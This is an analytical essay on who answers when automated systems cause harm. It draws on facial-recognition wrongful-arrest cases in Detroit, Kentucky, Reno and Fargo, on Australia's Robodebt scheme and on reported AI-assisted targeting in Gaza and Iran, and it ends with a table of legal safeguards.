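Agencies could fairly object that publishing a low detection rate would encourage the people they are looking for. Pooling the results of several systems and publishing them after a year's delay would reduce that risk, and very small numbers could appear as ranges. The third figure would be the most informative and the hardest to get, because somebody has to run the tests first. If an agency hasn't run any tests, the oversight body can publish that fact without revealing a secret.

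## Who answers when an overseen system causes harm?

When an agency acts against someone because of a system's wrong output, most oversight rules identify a person to answer for it, such as the officer who confirms a match, the commander who authorises an attack or the owner named in a register. Whether naming that person makes the agency accountable depends on what they could have done and what happens to everyone else who contributed to the harm.

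### Why a name may not be enough

Sceptics argue roughly as follows:

1. A person can fairly take the blame for a harm only if they could have known about the error and changed the outcome.
2. Many reviewers lack the time, information or authority to do so.
3. Blaming those reviewers is therefore unfair.
4. It also draws attention away from the people who bought the system, staffed the shift and set the rules, so the agency may name someone without anyone answering for the cause.

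The principle about knowledge and control doesn't excuse every kind of ignorance. An officer who left a passport unopened on the desk could have opened it and seen that the name was wrong. Whether a reviewer lacked time, information or authority depends on the facts of each case.

Elish (2016) gave the problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technological system. Elish adds that this can happen by accident.

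The blog Memex applies the term to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver, whose phone had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. She could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a monotonous job and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, so she was only partly to blame.

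Defenders of named reviewers reply that responsibility can also rest higher up, with the commander, the agency or the state. Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence even when the managers did nothing wrong, and states answer for the conduct of their armed forces. An agency can explain a decision, submit to judgement and compensate the victim without any single employee being at fault. The sceptics' first premise is therefore about blame, which is only part of accountability.

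Naming the officer responsible for a decision creates a record and gives the officer a reason to check the decision carefully, since they may have to explain it later. But the effect depends on which mistakes the agency punishes. If it disciplines officers for missing a wanted man but never for stopping an innocent one, an officer worried about discipline will confirm a doubtful match.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

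In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Detroit shop. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned Robert Williams's expired driving licence photo as a possible match. The Detroit police were supposed to investigate that lead.

According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, police instead put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who hadn't been in the shop and knew the thief only from the same poor footage. A detective then applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate facts that cast doubt on both the match and the line-up. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours.

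Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. The settlement ended the case, so no court decided how much of the fault was the detective's. The ACLU says the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. The department said, in a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*, that staff were following general policies on technology, identification and arrests. By either account, the detective had no specific rules for checking a match.

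The new rules do. According to ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), they include the following:

- Police may not hold a line-up based solely on a face match, and a match combined with a line-up is never enough to seek an arrest warrant.
- The detective must document independent evidence for the arrest, and two supervisors must sign off.
- Staff must record the quality of the image, and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but didn't come up as possible matches.
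- If prosecutors charge anyone, police must give them these forms, which defence lawyers may then be able to obtain.

Requiring a count of other photographs is clever because a match looks more like a coincidence if the database holds six pictures of a man and the software returned only one. Police must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

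### Seven officials and Porcha Woodruff

Porcha Woodruff was arrested in February 2023, before the settlement but after Detroit had written a policy on facial recognition. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the reviews and approvals that led to her arrest. Software returned 73 candidates for an image of a woman linked to a carjacking. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked her from a line-up that used an eight-year-old photograph of her. Detective LaShauntia Oliver wrote the warrant request, a captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

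Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the suspect plainly wasn't. She phoned her superior, who told her to ask about an alibi. She also tried to reach the prosecutor, and at the first hearing she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Oliver testified that the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was "above" her. Woodruff had contractions in detention and went to hospital after her release that evening, and the charges remained in place for almost three more weeks.

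The court found for the detective, Oliver, because Woodruff hadn't shown that Oliver knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate. The judge said Oliver may have been negligent in not mentioning that Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo the suspect didn't appear to have. The city had already left the case by agreement. The judge found the ACLU's arguments about facial recognition compelling but couldn't rule on them because Woodruff's lawyer hadn't adopted them. White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, reported that the lawyer planned to appeal.

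At least seven officials contributed to the match or the warrant, and none was held liable in the lawsuit. This supports the sceptics, but Oliver's role complicates their case. She could have investigated further before the arrest, but when she knew the truth afterwards, she couldn't act on it. Knowing the officials' names made it possible to reconstruct what happened, but it didn't give Woodruff a remedy.

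### When the officer could have checked

In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the legal news site Diario Judicial, reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer's software linked the man's face to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photograph with investigative tools and compared it with the video. Osorio spent 15 days in custody in January 2025, although he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

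In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the allegations are unproven. If they are true, he had time to investigate and worked under a department policy that treated a match as only a lead, so it would be fair to hold him responsible.

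Magistrates also act as reviewers, but they see only what the detective writes. In Osorio's case, the judge saw good reason to believe that a full account would have prevented the warrant. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon, a Florida man, similarly alleges that the officer who sought his arrest did not mention that the image was of poor quality or that licence-plate data suggested his vehicles weren't in the county. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* notes that the officer is now a corporal and that Dillon had to pledge the title to his truck to get bail.

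A case in Reno, Nevada, is closer to Elish's idea. In 2023 a casino's facial recognition software matched Jason Killinger to a banned customer, and a rookie officer, Richard Jager, arrested him even though his identity documents had a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager took full responsibility when he testified in January 2026. But he had phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest, and the department had no policy on facial recognition. A court that looked only at Jager's admission would miss the sergeant's role and the lack of a policy. Jager still had some power, since he held the documents, but he explained them away by suspecting a conspiracy with someone at the motor vehicle department.

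Angela Lipps's case suggests that much depends on the police who receive a facial recognition match. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her complaint, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Police in neighbouring Fargo went ahead, so if the complaint is right, the software didn't force the error.

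Lipps was in custody until 24 December. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, writes that police did not apologise to her for the months in jail. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps says she lost her home, car and belongings, and is seeking punitive damages from the detective personally as well as damages from the city.

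Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, as Attack of the Fanboy reports. The real number could be higher because some officers deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, according to an ACLU lawyer. In most of the known cases, police had been warned that a match was only a lead, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland. Many of these arrests therefore happened even though warnings and a responsible officer were already in place.

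### Robodebt removed the check

Australia's welfare agency had long checked claimants' reported incomes against tax records. When the figures differed, an officer investigated, often by asking the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, software sent debt notices without that investigation. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any gap between that average and the income they had reported as a debt unless they could disprove it.

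A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then honestly claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake at once. Instead, claimants had to do the checking, and might have to find payslips from years earlier.

In November 2019, in a case brought by the claimant Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was invalid. It later promised to refund about 470,000 debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. A year later, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct. Those who had already left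 the public service faced no penalty from that process.

In this case the state paid and no front-line reviewer took the blame, as those who want responsibility to sit higher up would wish. But the concession in court took about three years, and findings against individuals took eight. A reviewer who could have stopped notices in the first month would have helped claimants far more.

### Lavender and the 20-second review in Gaza

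The Israeli army says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently before an attack. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call that practice was very different. They described Lavender, an AI-powered database that at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its wide use after a sample suggested it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he would spend 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

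The army called some of the claims baseless. It said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts agree that Israel uses AI in targeting, but they disagree about the length of the reviews and the role of the database. They conflict less than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. There are six witnesses, but their claims are hard to test because they are anonymous. The army could resolve much of the disagreement by giving an independent investigator the times when analysts opened and approved each file.

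If the reported figures are right and the sample's accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were listed by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A check that short might catch a woman's name on a list of men but could hardly establish whether a man belonged to an armed group.

Palestinian civilians bore the consequences of any errors. No soldier or commander appears to have faced a public trial for relying on Lavender. Under the law of war, commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. If the testimony is accurate, whoever approved the list and set the pace bears more responsibility than an analyst who had dozens of names to clear that day. The analyst still shares some responsibility, because someone who knows that a check is meaningless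 can say so.

### What is known about the strikes on Iran

US Central Command confirmed in March 2026 that its forces were using advanced AI tools in the war against Iran, and said humans made the final targeting decisions. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days. Bloomberg reported that American forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System in attacks on 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

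The pace doesn't prove that reviews were superficial, because planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war and large teams can work in parallel. But the assurance about final decisions doesn't cover how much time people had or what information they could see.

It is still unclear whether AI played any part in the air strike on a school in Minab that killed about 170 civilians, most of them children. The authorities have been investigating. The cause could be an AI system, an old map, a person's mistake or some combination, and different people would be accountable in each case. Until investigators publish the information the analysts and commanders were using, it is speculation either to blame an AI error or to rule one out.

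A near miss in the spring is somewhat better documented, though the account comes from CNN's unnamed sources. They said that an American intelligence report written partly with AI wrongly claimed a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air to support an operation against the ship when further checks, apparently by people, exposed the error. The American framework in force at the time required a warning label only on intelligence reports based solely on AI.

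Families of people killed in such strikes have few ways to demand an answer. American and Israeli law largely bar claims for damages from combat, and the text on autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva gives victims no right to bring such claims. Families therefore depend mostly on military investigators, or on an international court that has jurisdiction.

### What makes an answer possible

These cases went wrong at different points, and different safeguards would have helped. The table shows where the law supplies each one.

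| Condition | What it would have changed | Where the law supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the output and the human's action | Could show how long analysts in Gaza spent on each target | EU AI Act from December 2027, with defence excluded; in Detroit, forms for each face search |
| Written reasons | A magistrate could have seen how weak the match to Williams was | Detroit settlement; Canada's directive for high-level systems, as explanations to the person affected |
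| Notice to the person | Claimants under Robodebt could have challenged the averaging sooner | UK Data (Use and Access) Act; EU AI Act for high-risk decisions, from December 2027 |
| Appeal or human review | A person could have corrected a debt before it was collected | GDPR, with exceptions; UK Act; OMB's memorandum "when appropriate" |
| Power to suspend | Someone could have stopped the Robodebt notices | EU AI Act, for risky systems; OMB's memorandum, for systems that don't comply |

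Courts have been most willing to enforce people's rights to be told that a system is assessing them and to be given reasons for the result. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people as possible welfare fraudsters, partly because the people assessed couldn't find out how it had assessed them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated credit decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data, and that providing a formula isn't enough.

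Notice matters just as much in criminal cases, because the defence can't challenge a search it doesn't know about. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* points out that a police report may credit an identification to an officer's experience when it came from software. Francisco Arteaga, a defendant in New Jersey, could seek details of the facial recognition search that had led police to him only because he knew about it. In 2023 a state appeals court ordered prosecutors to give him those details, including information about the search's error rates.

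In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The force had relied on an officer reviewing each match, but the judges replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when they try to recognise strangers. The force was responsible for investigating the software and couldn't pass that duty to the reviewing officer.

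Settlements enforce less than rulings do. Another man who sued Detroit over a wrongful arrest settled in August 2024, before the court had decided whether the detective was immune, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Unusually, a judge can enforce the terms of the Williams settlement for other people's benefit, but only in Detroit and until 2028.

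Courts have done less to secure the power to suspend than any other condition, and most versions of that power apply to a whole system. Switching off Detroit's software on the day of Woodruff's arrest would not have released her. Oliver needed a prosecutor who answered the phone, or the authority to free someone she knew was innocent. The Detroit settlement adds several checks before an arrest, but the ACLU's summary lists no quick way to reverse one. The city could keep a prosecutor on call for these cases and require a decision within an hour of a detective's written report that police have the wrong person.
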